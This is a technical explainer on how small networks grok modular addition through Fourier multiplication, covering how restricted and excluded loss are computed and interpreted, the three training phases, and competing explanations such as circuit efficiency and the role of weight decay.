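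Random initial weights probably determine which frequencies a network ends up with. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in two-layer networks without attention. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, which all grow at first. The frequency that comes to dominate the neuron is usually one that starts out relatively strong and whose input and output waves are already well aligned, because its growth speeds up before the others' does.

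Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on 21 networks trained with weight decay, varying the amount of training data or the clock size, or adding a second layer. They concluded that all of these networks use some version of Fourier multiplication, with two to five key frequencies. In most of them, the five-cosine type of fit explained over 90% of the variance in the logits, but in one network trained on 80% of the pairs it explained only 64%. Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay had five to nine key frequencies, and their embeddings weren't concentrated on a few frequencies.

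Researchers have since found related structure in other networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one after another, and confirms by intervening on the weights that accuracy depends on the frequencies. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theory to sums of more than two numbers and finds similar patterns in one-layer transformers. A transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 appears to use every frequency when analysed with the ordinary Fourier transform. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of transform. With one suited to multiplication, the embedding again has only a few strong frequencies, so a failure to find simple structure can mean that the researcher used the wrong transform.

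### What the first account left open

About 5% of the variance in the main network's logits doesn't fit the five cosines. The network doesn't need this part to answer correctly, since its loss improves when the cosines replace the logits, but the ablations don't show where it comes from. The individual behaviour of the 79 less regular neurons is also unexplained. Nanda and colleagues left them unchanged when they replaced the other 433 with formulas. The test that kept only the ten key combinations did include these 79 neurons, so anything useful they contribute must pass through those combinations.

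A larger gap concerns the MLP. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the original analysis described the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how its neurons turn one into the other. A neuron only takes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, and it isn't obvious how this multiplies two waves.

Yip and colleagues studied transformers whose attention always gives $a$ and $b$ equal weight, on a clock with 59 positions. Attention can't form any products in these networks. The MLP receives sums of waves, which obey the identity

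$$\cos(wa) + \cos(wb) = 2\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The second factor already depends on $a+b$, but at half the required frequency. Cutting off the negative half of a wave adds a component at twice the original frequency, so the neuron produces the required wave in $a+b$, along with several unwanted ones.

The unwanted waves cancel when the network adds up many neurons. Each neuron's input wave has its own phase $\phi$, which is a shift along the circle, and its output weights form a wave in $c$ with a phase of $2\phi$. If the phases cover the circle evenly, the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

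$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \frac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Yip and colleagues describe each neuron as one rectangle in a numerical estimate of this integral. In their main network, the estimate was off by 3–5%. They also used the weights alone, without running the network on every input, to prove an upper limit on the error, but this limit was 48–70%, much higher than the actual error.

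The account fits many but not all of the 151 networks trained. In 100 of them, every neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. Of those 100, 78 showed a close match between doubled input phases and output phases at all key frequencies, and 54 passed a rough test for evenly spaced phases.

He and colleagues found the same doubling of phases in networks without attention, on a clock with 23 positions. To test which property of the neurons matters, they replaced ReLU in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 answers, with the identity function or the cube. The absolute value and the square give a positive result for both positive and negative inputs, which creates the wave at double frequency. With the identity function and the cube, contributions from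 neurons with opposite phases cancel.

Yip and colleagues also show that small leftover components can be useful. The factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ is close to zero when $a$ and $b$ lie on opposite sides of the circle, so their waves cancel and the main frequency provides little information about the sum. Most neurons have a weaker second frequency, usually double the first, which increases the correct answer's lead for exactly these pairs. If we described each neuron by a single frequency, we would treat this contribution as noise.

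Researchers still disagree somewhat about where the products arise when attention is free to vary. McCracken and colleagues model the input to a first-layer neuron as one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$, with no products, and contrast this with the products in Nanda and colleagues' formulas. The descriptions differ partly because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs, after ReLU. But *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) also reports a network with trainable attention in which plain sums accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the inputs to a group of neurons. In that network the multiplication has to happen in the MLP. Nanda and colleagues' main network, which had a larger modulus, had two attention heads that formed products, so how much of the multiplication happens in attention and how much in the MLP may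 depend on how the network is trained.

It is also unclear why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that gradient descent doesn't have to find waves just because a network can represent addition with them, and that He and colleagues' analysis already assumes that waves are the right way to describe the weights. It instead looks for an explanation in the statistics of the training data.

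These questions don't affect how to split the logits. The split depends on the key frequencies and on the general rule producing waves in $a+b$, and ablations of the finished network support both.

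## How restricted loss and excluded loss are computed

Restricted loss and excluded loss are computed by repeating two ablations of the finished network on copies saved during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits, and excluded loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are deleted.

### From a post to a paper

Nanda and Lieberum (2022) introduced excluded loss in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The post appeared on 15 August 2022, about a month after Barak and colleagues' paper on sparse parity. This original version of excluded loss deleted one key frequency at a time, giving a separate curve for each. Nanda and Lieberum also tracked trig loss, a companion measure that kept only the key-frequency waves.

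In their January 2023 paper, Nanda and colleagues deleted all the key frequencies at once, and trig loss became restricted loss. In their statement of contributions, they credit Neel Nanda with both losses and Jacob Steinhardt with the idea of presenting them as progress measures. They presented the work later that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations.

### The procedure

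For the main run, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Train the network to the end, saving a copy of its weights (a checkpoint) at regular intervals.
2. Find the key frequencies in the finished network. To do this, take the table of weights that connects the 512 neurons to the 113 answers, apply the Fourier transform over the answers, and note which frequencies have clearly non-zero coefficients.
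3. Load a checkpoint and compute its logits for all 12,769 questions, which gives one 113 × 113 table for each answer.
4. Apply the two-dimensional Fourier transform to each of these 113 tables.
5. For restricted loss, delete everything except the constant term and the key-frequency waves in $a+b$. For excluded loss, delete the key-frequency waves in $a+b$ and keep everything else.
6. Transform the tables back into logits.
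7. Compute the cross-entropy loss. For excluded loss, average over the training pairs only. For restricted loss, average over all the pairs.
8. Do the same for the next checkpoint, using the same key frequencies.

Choosing the key frequencies takes some judgement about which coefficients count as non-zero. The choice is clear in the main run. Balcells (2024) replicated the analysis in *Grokking Modular Addition* and found the same five frequencies with a different method, which looks for the frequency that accounts for most of each neuron's activity. The choice can be harder for other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that networks trained on modular subtraction also depend on some non-key frequencies, which restricted loss leaves out.

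The arithmetic also needs more precision than usual. A loss of $10^{-7}$ means the correct answer has a probability of about 0.9999999, and standard 32-bit numbers just below 1 are $6\times10^{-8}$ apart. Balcells' code therefore uses a high-precision version of cross-entropy.

### The same steps as formulas

Let $Z_c(a,b)$ be a checkpoint's logit for answer $c$ on the question $a+b$, let $P = 113$ and $w_k = 2\pi k/P$, and let $K$ be the set of key frequencies. The strength of each key wave in the table for answer $c$ is

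$$\alpha_{k,c} = \frac{2}{P^2}\sum_{a,b} Z_c(a,b)\cos(w_k(a+b))$$

$$\beta_{k,c} = \frac{2}{P^2}\sum_{a,b} Z_c(a,b)\sin(w_k(a+b))$$

The projection operator $\Pi_K$ keeps just these waves:

$$(\Pi_K Z)_c(a,b) = \sum_{k \in K}\left[\alpha_{k,c}\cos(w_k(a+b)) + \beta_{k,c}\sin(w_k(a+b))\right]$$

A second projection, $\Pi_0$, replaces every entry in a table by the table's average, which is the constant term. Write $\ell(z, y)$ for the cross-entropy loss of logits $z$ when the correct answer is $y$, $D$ for the set of all pairs and $T$ for the training pairs. Then, with sums taken modulo 113,

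$$L_{\text{restricted}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(a,b)\in D} \ell\big((\Pi_0 Z + \Pi_K Z)(a,b),\; a+b\big)$$

$$L_{\text{excluded}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(a,b)\in T} \ell\big((Z - \Pi_K Z)(a,b),\; a+b\big)$$

Each table has 113 entries for every value of the sum modulo 113. For example, the entries for 0 + 17, 1 + 16 and 60 + 70 all have the sum 17. Averaging the entries that share a sum reduces the table to a list of 113 numbers, and an ordinary one-dimensional Fourier transform of that list gives the same coefficients as the projection.

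### Ten, twenty or forty terms

Nanda and colleagues give two different counts of the key-frequency terms. They mention 20 terms for the five frequencies when defining restricted loss, but set all but 40 terms to zero in the corresponding ablation of the finished network. Waves in $a+b$ alone require only ten terms. These three counts correspond to three sets of functions.

| Terms at each key frequency | Total for five | What they can represent |
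|---|---|---|
| $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ | 10 | Waves in $a+b$ |
| The four products of a cosine or sine in $a$ with a cosine or sine in $b$ | 20 | Waves in $a+b$ and in $a-b$ |
| The four products, plus $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$ | 40 | All of these, and waves in $a$ or $b$ alone |

Nanda and colleagues don't explain the figure of 40, but it matches the eight non-constant terms per frequency that Balcells lists.

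The losses almost certainly use the ten waves. The definition of restricted loss uses $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, and Nanda and Lieberum describe excluding one frequency as deleting two directions. Balcells, who attributes most of the code for this part to Nanda, also projects the logits onto those two functions at each frequency. If so, the figure of 20 is the number of wave products needed to write out the ten functions. Each function combines two products in a fixed ratio, so the 20 coefficients can't vary independently.

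The narrower set gives a lower loss on the finished network. In Balcells' replication, keeping the ten waves and the constant term cut the loss from $2.0\times10^{-7}$ to $1.1\times10^{-9}$, whereas keeping 40 terms in the original ablation cut it by only 70%. The two evaluations may differ in other ways.

### Why memorisation should survive the deletion

Excluded loss relies on an assumption by Nanda and colleagues that a memorised solution would be spread over the Fourier terms, so that deleting a few would hardly affect it. The squared size of a table of unrelated numbers is, on average, divided evenly among the 12,769 terms, so ten of them account for less than 0.1% of it.

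Memorised answers aren't quite unrelated numbers, however, because correct answers follow the pattern $a+b$ even when a network has stored them one by one. A constructed lookup table shows how much this matters. Suppose a network adds 20 to the correct answer's logit on every training pair and outputs zeros otherwise, and 30% of the pairs for each sum are in the training data. In the table for answer $c$, the entries whose sum is $c$ then average 6, and the entries for every other sum average 0. With the five key frequencies of the main run, the projection gives the correct answer a logit of

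$$6 \times \frac{2}{113} \times 5 \approx 0.53$$

Excluded loss deletes this part, which leaves the correct answer with a logit of about 19.5 on the training pairs. The loss rises from $2.3\times10^{-7}$ to $4.0\times10^{-7}$, which is still almost zero, so the assumption holds closely but not exactly for this table.

Restricted loss for the same lookup table is 4.21, a little below the 4.73 of a network with no information. The network has learned no rule, but the projection averages over the training pairs and so carries some of their correct answers to the test pairs. A small fall in restricted loss is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a general rule, while a fall to near zero is much stronger evidence because stored answers contribute so little to each key wave.

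### Which pairs to score

Nanda and colleagues measure excluded loss on the training data because memorisation gives correct answers only there. Without the key frequencies, a network would do badly on test pairs at every checkpoint, whether or not it had begun to learn a rule. On training pairs, the loss stays low for as long as memorisation alone is good enough. Balcells describes excluded loss as covering the whole dataset, but the code computes it only on the training pairs.

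Computing excluded loss requires the network's logits on the test pairs, but not their correct answers, because the Fourier transform is taken over the full table. Any two different waves are uncorrelated over the full table, so deleting one leaves the others unchanged. This doesn't hold over an irregular 30% of the table, where the waves are correlated.

The choice of pairs makes almost no difference to restricted loss. After the projection, the logits depend only on $a+b$, so all 113 pairs with the same sum, about 34 of which are in the training data, get the same logits and the same loss. The training and test averages can differ only because some sums occur slightly more often in one set than in the other. Nanda and Lieberum found nearly the same trig loss on training and test data and concluded that it tracks only the general rule, and Balcells drew a similar conclusion. But this result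 follows almost automatically from the definition, and the constructed lookup table would produce it too.

### Why restricted loss keeps the constant term

The constant term is the average logit for each answer over all the questions. It can make the network favour some answers overall, but it can't help the network distinguish between questions. The main network has no bias weights in its output layer, so these averages come mostly from the average activity of the neurons. That activity can't be negative, so the average logits are likely to be nonzero.

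Deleting the constant offset would change the balance between answers for a reason unrelated to the key frequencies. Balcells' code adds the offset back after the projection as a "bias correction". Excluded loss also keeps the offset, since it deletes only the key waves. The offset is therefore the only part that both losses keep.

### How to read the curves

A falling restricted loss means that the key-frequency part of the logits is getting better at the task. A rising excluded loss is also a sign of progress, because it means that the rest of the logits no longer gives the right answers to the training questions on its own.

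The table gives the expected values for four idealised networks. "High" means around 4.73 or above.

| What the network contains | Training loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | High | High | High |
| A memorised solution only | Near 0 | High | Near 0 |
| A memorised solution and a general rule, each strong enough alone | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| A general rule only | Near 0 | Near 0 | High |

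Excluded loss measures how much the network relies on the general rule. It rises only as the memorised solution becomes too weak to produce the right answers on its own. If the network built a complete rule but kept its memorised solution at full strength, excluded loss would stay near zero.

Interpreting a rise in excluded loss also requires the training loss, because both losses would rise if the network forgot its training examples. If excluded loss rises while training loss stays low, the key frequencies must be making up for the rest of the logits, which now fit the training data less well.

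### Variants

Excluding a single frequency, as in the original post, shows when the network starts to depend on that frequency. But it understates how much the network depends on all of them together, because the network can still work out the answer from the remaining frequencies. Balcells did a similar test on the finished network, removing the neurons for one key frequency at a time. The loss rose from $2\times10^{-7}$ to between 0.0002 and 0.024. Those are large increases, but the network would still have given the correct answer a high probability on most questions.

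Nanda and colleagues also suggest a version that doesn't need the finished network. It computes excluded loss separately for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and takes the largest value:

$$\max_{1 \le k \le 56} L_{\text{excluded}}^{(k)}$$

A researcher could track this measure during training without knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, but would still have to assume that the solution consists of waves in $a+b$. Nanda and colleagues left out the plots because they looked broadly similar to those for ordinary excluded loss.

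Restricted accuracy is the accuracy of the same logits used for restricted loss, which makes it easier to misread. In the constructed lookup table, the correct answer has a restricted logit of 0.53 and no wrong answer has more than 0.28. Restricted accuracy is therefore 100%, even on test pairs, although the network has only memorised. Restricted accuracy could be lower for a real memorising network, because it also produces large wrong logits on test pairs, which add noise to the projection.

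Two further measures track the waves directly. Nanda and colleagues fitted the five cosines $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ to the logits at each checkpoint and recorded the coefficients, which measure how strongly each cosine is present. Balcells computed the share of the logits' variance that the key waves explain. Unlike a loss, this share stays the same if all the logits double, so it doesn't reflect how confident the answers are.

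Deleting any part of a network might damage it, so a comparison with random frequencies makes the result easier to interpret. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) includes this control in experiments with modulus 31. It ranks the input frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights, then keeps or removes the top few and measures test accuracy. The control does the same with an equal number of randomly chosen frequencies, averaged over 20 draws for each network. These ablations act on the network's input, not its logits, so the scores aren't directly comparable with restricted and excluded loss.

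### The Gini coefficient and the size of the weights

Nanda and colleagues track two other quantities alongside the losses. Lawrence Chan devised the first, which measures how far the network's weights are concentrated on a few frequencies. It applies the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, to the strengths of the Fourier components. For strengths $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_n$, the coefficient is

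$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\,x_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all the components have equal strength and close to 1 if one component has all the strength. If five of 56 frequencies had equal strength and the others had none, it would be 51/56, or 0.91. Nanda and colleagues compute it for both the embedding and the table of weights from neurons to answers.

The Gini coefficient can be computed from the weights alone, without test questions, correct answers or a list of key frequencies. But it doesn't show whether the network uses its strongest frequencies to add, and a network can generalise without a high value. In one-layer networks trained with weight decay on 40% to 90% of the pairs, the embedding's coefficient ended between 0.62 and 0.80. In networks trained with dropout it was only 0.19 to 0.26, although all of them answered more than 99% of test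 questions correctly.

The other quantity is the sum of the squares of all the weights in the network, $\sum_i \theta_i^2$. A researcher can compute it for any network without knowing the network's algorithm. By itself, it doesn't show whether a network is building a rule or storing the same answers with smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues use it to check when weight decay is having an effect.

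### What the calculation requires

Researchers can compute the standard versions of both losses only after training, because the key frequencies must come from the finished network of the same run. Public checkpoints make this easier. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* provides 400 checkpoints of a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, saved every 100 epochs.

Computing either loss also requires the network's logits for every possible question. For 400 checkpoints of the modular-addition network, that means running about 5.1 million questions in total, which takes little compute for a network this small. Nanda and colleagues also observed grokking on the addition of two five-digit numbers, which has about $10^{10}$ possible questions for each checkpoint. A researcher could estimate the wave coefficients from a random sample, but the waves would overlap slightly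 and the estimates would contain sampling error.

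## What the two losses show: memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues used the bends in the main run's curves to divide training into three phases, which they call memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. Excluded loss rises during circuit formation while training and test loss stay flat, and test loss drops only during cleanup.

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
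|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls almost to zero | Flat | Stays low, ends slightly lower |
| Test loss | High | High and flat | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls with training loss | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Sum of squared weights | Rises | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |
| Gini coefficients | Almost flat | Rise slowly | Rise sharply |

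After about epoch 14,000, the curves settle.

### From curves to phases

During memorisation, excluded loss falls along with training loss while restricted loss stays high, as expected of a network that is only storing answers.

From epoch 1,400, excluded loss rises while the network still fits the training data, so the network is relying more and more on the key waves for its answers. The curves for excluding one key frequency at a time show the same gradual shift, and the coefficients of the five fitted cosines grow smoothly.

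At epoch 5,000, the network already relies partly on the rule it will eventually use, even though its test scores have barely changed. This is the main evidence against the random-walk account of grokking.

The key frequencies come from the finished network, which could make training look more directed than it was. Even a random path, traced back from its end point, seems to have been approaching that point. But Nanda and colleagues report broadly similar curves for the version of excluded loss that takes the maximum over all 56 frequencies, which doesn't use the finished network. Excluded loss also measures what the training answers depend on at each checkpoint, not just how close the weights are to their final values.

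### Why test loss drops last

In the constructed example with a general part $g$ and a memorised part $m$, every test answer stayed wrong until $g$ exceeded $m$. The end of circuit formation looks similar. The key waves already account for much of the training performance, but on test pairs the memorising component still shifts the output towards wrong answers. Accuracy based on the key waves alone also improves before ordinary test accuracy, though a lookup table can also score well on this measure.

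The curves indicate that the generalising circuit is well developed by the time cleanup begins. Nanda and colleagues describe it as complete by then, but restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, bending at about the time test loss starts to drop, and the Gini coefficients rise fastest in this phase. The circuit is therefore still getting stronger while the memorising component fades.

The constructed example shows why we would expect both changes together. Lowering $m$ from 12 to 4 while keeping $g$ at 8 would cut test loss from 4.0 to 0.05 but raise training loss from $2.3\times10^{-7}$ to $7\times10^{-4}$. To keep training loss at its old level, $g$ has to grow as $m$ shrinks.

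Loss can also drop suddenly when there is no memorisation to clean up. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on three other tasks: adding five-digit numbers, continuing a repeated sequence, and picking out the one large number in a list. The networks saw fresh random examples at every step, as in the parity experiments, so they had nothing to memorise. The loss still fell abruptly, and in five-digit addition it dropped separately for each digit of the answer. When the researchers limited the training data to 700 examples for addition and 512 for each of the other two tasks, the networks grokked.

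Nanda and colleagues suspect that these drops come from how circuits form. Each part of a circuit helps little until the other parts are partly in place, so the gradients are weak at first and grow as the parts develop together. The relevant weights in the idealised parity network grew in the same way. If this is right, some of the suddenness in modular addition comes from how the network learns the rule, not from how it removes stored answers.

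Excluded loss covers only training pairs. It can show that the rest of the logits no longer gives the right answers on those pairs, but not whether the rest still favours wrong answers on test pairs. There may therefore be much left to remove at the start of cleanup, even though excluded loss has levelled off by then.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, found signs of such a remnant in a similar network. They split its logits into a part made of waves in $a+b-c$, at all 56 frequencies, and a remainder, then tracked how much each part added to the correct answer's logit. In one randomly picked run, the remainder added almost nothing after step 4,000, yet test loss kept falling. They take this to mean that training was still removing the memorising component's wrong answers on test pairs.

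This split overstates the general rule's contribution, as Varma and colleagues point out, because stored correct answers also follow the pattern $a+b$. The constructed lookup table contains no rule and adds 20 to each stored answer's logit. Waves at all 56 frequencies would account for about 6 of that 20, compared with 0.53 for the five key frequencies. The memorising component could therefore still have been contributing when the non-wave part reached zero.

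### What the curves leave to inference

The curves show directly that the training answers come to depend on the key waves before test loss drops, but not that weight decay removes the memorising component. Nobody has worked out how this network stores its examples, so Nanda and colleagues can't measure the memorising component itself, only what remains after they delete the key waves.

Their evidence for the role of weight decay is that the sum of squared weights falls during circuit formation and faster during cleanup. They argue that the finished circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay removes the memorised answers. This is plausible, but the sum covers the whole network, so it doesn't show which weights are shrinking.

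Varma and colleagues examined a run in which the weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) fell between steps 200 and 1,500, while the wave part and the non-wave part both added more to the correct answer. They suggest that training may have been removing weights that did nothing useful. The weight norm can therefore fall while a memorising component is still getting stronger.

Training without weight decay is a more direct test. In a typical run of this kind plotted by Nanda and colleagues, excluded loss never rose. The circuit therefore doesn't seem to form at all in this setting without weight decay or some substitute. Because weight decay was off for the whole run, the result is stronger evidence about circuit formation than about cleanup. Testing cleanup separately requires changing the weight decay partway through training, as later experiments do with short pulses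 of weight decay during the plateau.

### Other seeds, architectures and amounts of data

Nanda and colleagues found the same three phases in the four runs with other random seeds. Memorisation took about the same time in all five runs, while the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied with the starting weights or the choice of training pairs. The published curves for the four extra runs show restricted loss and the Gini coefficients, but not excluded loss.

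The phases are harder to separate in two-layer transformers because their loss spiked during training. In the one run for which Nanda and colleagues plot excluded loss, it still changed fairly smoothly before the network grokked.

The share of pairs used for training hardly affected how fast the network memorised, but it did affect when or whether the network generalised. The table combines these runs with others that used a different modulus. The numbers of training pairs are calculated from the percentages.

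| Modulus | Share in training | Training pairs | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | 843 | 1 | Did not generalise |
| 53 | 30% | 843 | 5 | Grokked |
| 113 | 10% | 1,277 | 1 | Did not generalise in 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 30% | 3,831 | 1 | Grokked |
| 113 | 60% | 7,661 | 1 | Generalised at once |
| 401 | 10% | 16,080 | 1 | Did not generalise |
| 401 | 20% | 32,160 | 1 | Generalised at once |
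| 401 | 30% | 48,240 | 0.3 to 8 | Generalised at once |

Nanda and colleagues explain the results for moduli 53 and 401 by how large the weights must be to memorise the table. Small weights are enough for a small table, so weight decay has to be stronger before the rule becomes the better option, whereas the rule is better from the start when the table is large. The number of pairs can't be the whole explanation, because 16,080 pairs were too few at modulus 401 while 3,831 were enough at modulus 113.

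### Other regularisers and the strength of weight decay

When Nanda and colleagues used dropout on the MLP's units instead of weight decay, all three seeds grokked if each unit had a 20% or 50% chance of being switched off. They also tried an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the loss and tends to push many of them to exactly zero. No network grokked at any of the three penalty strengths they tested.

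They speculate that weight decay and dropout encourage a network to spread a computation over many neurons, as Fourier multiplication requires, while an ℓ1 penalty encourages it to use only a few. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient, whereas the ℓ1 penalty went through the optimiser with the rest of the loss. The failure might therefore be due to how they applied the penalty.

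The paper contradicts itself on how weight decay affects the timing of grokking. Its appendix states that weaker decay slows grokking, but gives average times of about 3,000 epochs for a decay of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 for a decay of 1, and 20,000 for a decay of 3. The figures for 0.3 and 3 are almost certainly swapped, because the main text and the caption to the loss curves for these runs both describe grokking as slower with weaker decay. In an earlier run with the same kind of network, a decay of 0.01 still led to grokking but took about 60 times as long as a decay of 1. With the swap corrected, the averages also roughly fit a delay proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which is the scaling that *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* derives for very weak decay.

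### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues offer a reason why weight decay should favour the rule over stored answers. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so a network that already gets every training answer right can still lower its loss by making its logits larger. This normally takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. If two circuits fit the training data, the network can reduce the sum of its loss and the weight penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

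On this account, grokking occurs only when a task has both a memorising and a generalising solution, and the generalising solution is more efficient but slower to learn than the memorising one.

Varma and colleagues used a simulation without a neural network to test whether these conditions are enough. The simulation adds the outputs of two fixed lookup tables. One is correct on all inputs, and the other is correct on training inputs but wrong on test inputs. Gradient descent learns a strength for each table. Each strength is the product of two numbers, so a table whose numbers start small grows slowly. The relevant starting value was 0.005 for the general table and 1 for the memorising one, which makes the general table's initial growth 40,000 times slower.

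When the general table had half the norm of the memorising one, the simulation grokked. The general table barely grew until around step 2,500, then replaced the memorising one. When the general table had twice the norm, test loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, training and test loss fell together. The simulation shows that the three conditions can produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

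The evidence from real networks comes from tests of an argument about training set size. Extra data shouldn't make a circuit that implements the rule less efficient, because the rule already gives the right answer on any new example. A memorising circuit should become less efficient as data is added, because it has to store each new example. At some critical dataset size, the two circuits are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on modular addition with modulus 113, using a one-layer transformer with the same dimensions as the main network.

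- **Memorisation gets more expensive.** To get networks that could only memorise, they trained on random labels. To get networks that had almost only the rule, they trained on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from waves in $a+b-c$. For a given logit size, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, and the others didn't. Results varied a lot between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some that used the rule.
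- **Generalisation can be undone.** They trained networks on the full table and then continued on a small part of it. If that part was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero, with a sharp transition as its size varied. They call this ungrokking.
- **The transition doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay.** Efficiency determines the critical size, so the strength of weight decay should affect only the speed. The curves for different strengths almost coincided, and the same was true for most of the other tasks they tried.
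- **Generalisation can stop partway.** Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, such as 83%. The theory allows for this outcome but doesn't require it.

Ungrokking is the most informative of these results because the network loses a rule that still fits all its training data. The training loss alone does little to explain this. Training favours whichever circuit is more efficient on the current dataset, which explains both the change and why generalisation normally lasts when the dataset stays the same.

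These experiments also suggest that some networks that failed to grok may only have needed more time. One run with 1,532 pairs, or 12% of the table, took 8 million epochs to reach 55% test accuracy and stayed there for another 10 million before it generalised fully. Nanda and colleagues stopped their runs after 40,000 epochs. Extra time could also reconcile the two papers on modulus 53, where a network generalised with a weight decay of 5 but not with 1. If the critical size doesn't depend on weight decay, the network with the weaker setting should have generalised eventually.

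The critical size depends partly on how a network is trained. A network trained from scratch reached 70% test accuracy with about 2,000 pairs, while networks that had first learned from the full table did so with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

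The circuit efficiency account keeps the three phases and makes the proposed explanation of cleanup more credible, but it doesn't explain the length of the plateau. It assumes that the generalising circuit develops slowly, and Varma and colleagues list the cause of this slowness as an open question.

### Grokking without weight decay

In Power and colleagues' main example, the network grokked without weight decay, so weight decay isn't always necessary for grokking. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They speculate, but did not test, that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, and that the speed of the transition depends on the combined effect of this preference and weight decay. This would explain why weaker weight decay slows grokking but doesn't always prevent it.

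Sudden loss spikes are another candidate, and Nanda and colleagues suspect that they act as a hidden regulariser. Vimal Thilak and others call these spikes slingshots and proposed them as a cause of grokking. Nanda and colleagues produced slingshots in a one-layer network by calculating the loss with less numerical precision. Once the network has memorised its data, many gradients are so small that they round to zero, while others remain. An optimiser such as AdamW, which scales its steps by the size of recent gradients, can then take a very large step.

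Many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks grokked without slingshots, so slingshots aren't necessary for grokking when weight decay is present. They might still explain why some networks grok without weight decay.

These cases limit the claim about causes more than the description of the phases. Some pressure other than weight decay could produce the same sequence of memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. Nanda and colleagues plot excluded loss for one run without weight decay, but that run never grokked, so it can't show whether this happens. Testing it would require computing both losses for a network that groks without weight decay.

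### Is weight decay enough?

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, raise the opposite objection, that weight decay isn't sufficient for generalisation. They argue that once a network has fitted its training data, weight decay makes the embeddings uniform, with consecutive numbers represented by similar vectors. This leads to the correct answer on a test question only if the training data include a pair with the same answer nearby in the addition table. For example, 60 + 70 has the same answer as 61 + 69 and is close to it in the table.

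They tested this by controlling which parts of the table the training set covered, using modulus 97 and a weight decay of 1. When they trained on a random 30% of the table, test accuracy reached 100%. They then excluded a square or a strip of the table from training and chose the training pairs at random from the rest. Test accuracy peaked at 99% with a square of side 30 excluded and at 57% with side 60. It peaked at 90% with a strip of width 40 excluded and at 33% with width 60, and with width 67 the network no longer grokked.

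These results show that weight decay doesn't guarantee full generalisation, but part of the effect might come from having less data. Gu and colleagues don't say clearly whether the training set was 30% of the whole table or 30% of the pairs outside the strip. In the second case, the widest strip would leave fewer than 900 training pairs, which could be too few to generalise from, however they were arranged.

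They also propose a progress measure based on their theory, the main embedding difference:

$$\text{MED} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\left\lVert \phi(i+1)-\phi(i)\right\rVert$$

Here $p$ is the modulus, $\phi(i)$ is the embedding of the number $i$, and $\phi(p)$ means $\phi(0)$. The measure is the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers. It needs no Fourier transform, no list of key frequencies and no test questions. Gu and colleagues report that it changed in step with test loss for moduli 47, 97, 211 and 379.

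However, a fall in this measure is hard to interpret. Halving every embedding also halves the measure, even though the arrangement of the embeddings is unchanged. Weight decay can therefore lower the measure without the network getting any closer to learning a rule. In networks with more layers, Gu and colleagues found that the measure kept falling while test accuracy swung widely.

The idea that consecutive numbers should be close together also fits poorly with Fourier multiplication, whose embeddings are regular in a different way. At frequency 52, consecutive numbers are almost half a turn apart, on nearly opposite sides of the circle. At four of the main network's five key frequencies, they are more than a quarter turn apart.

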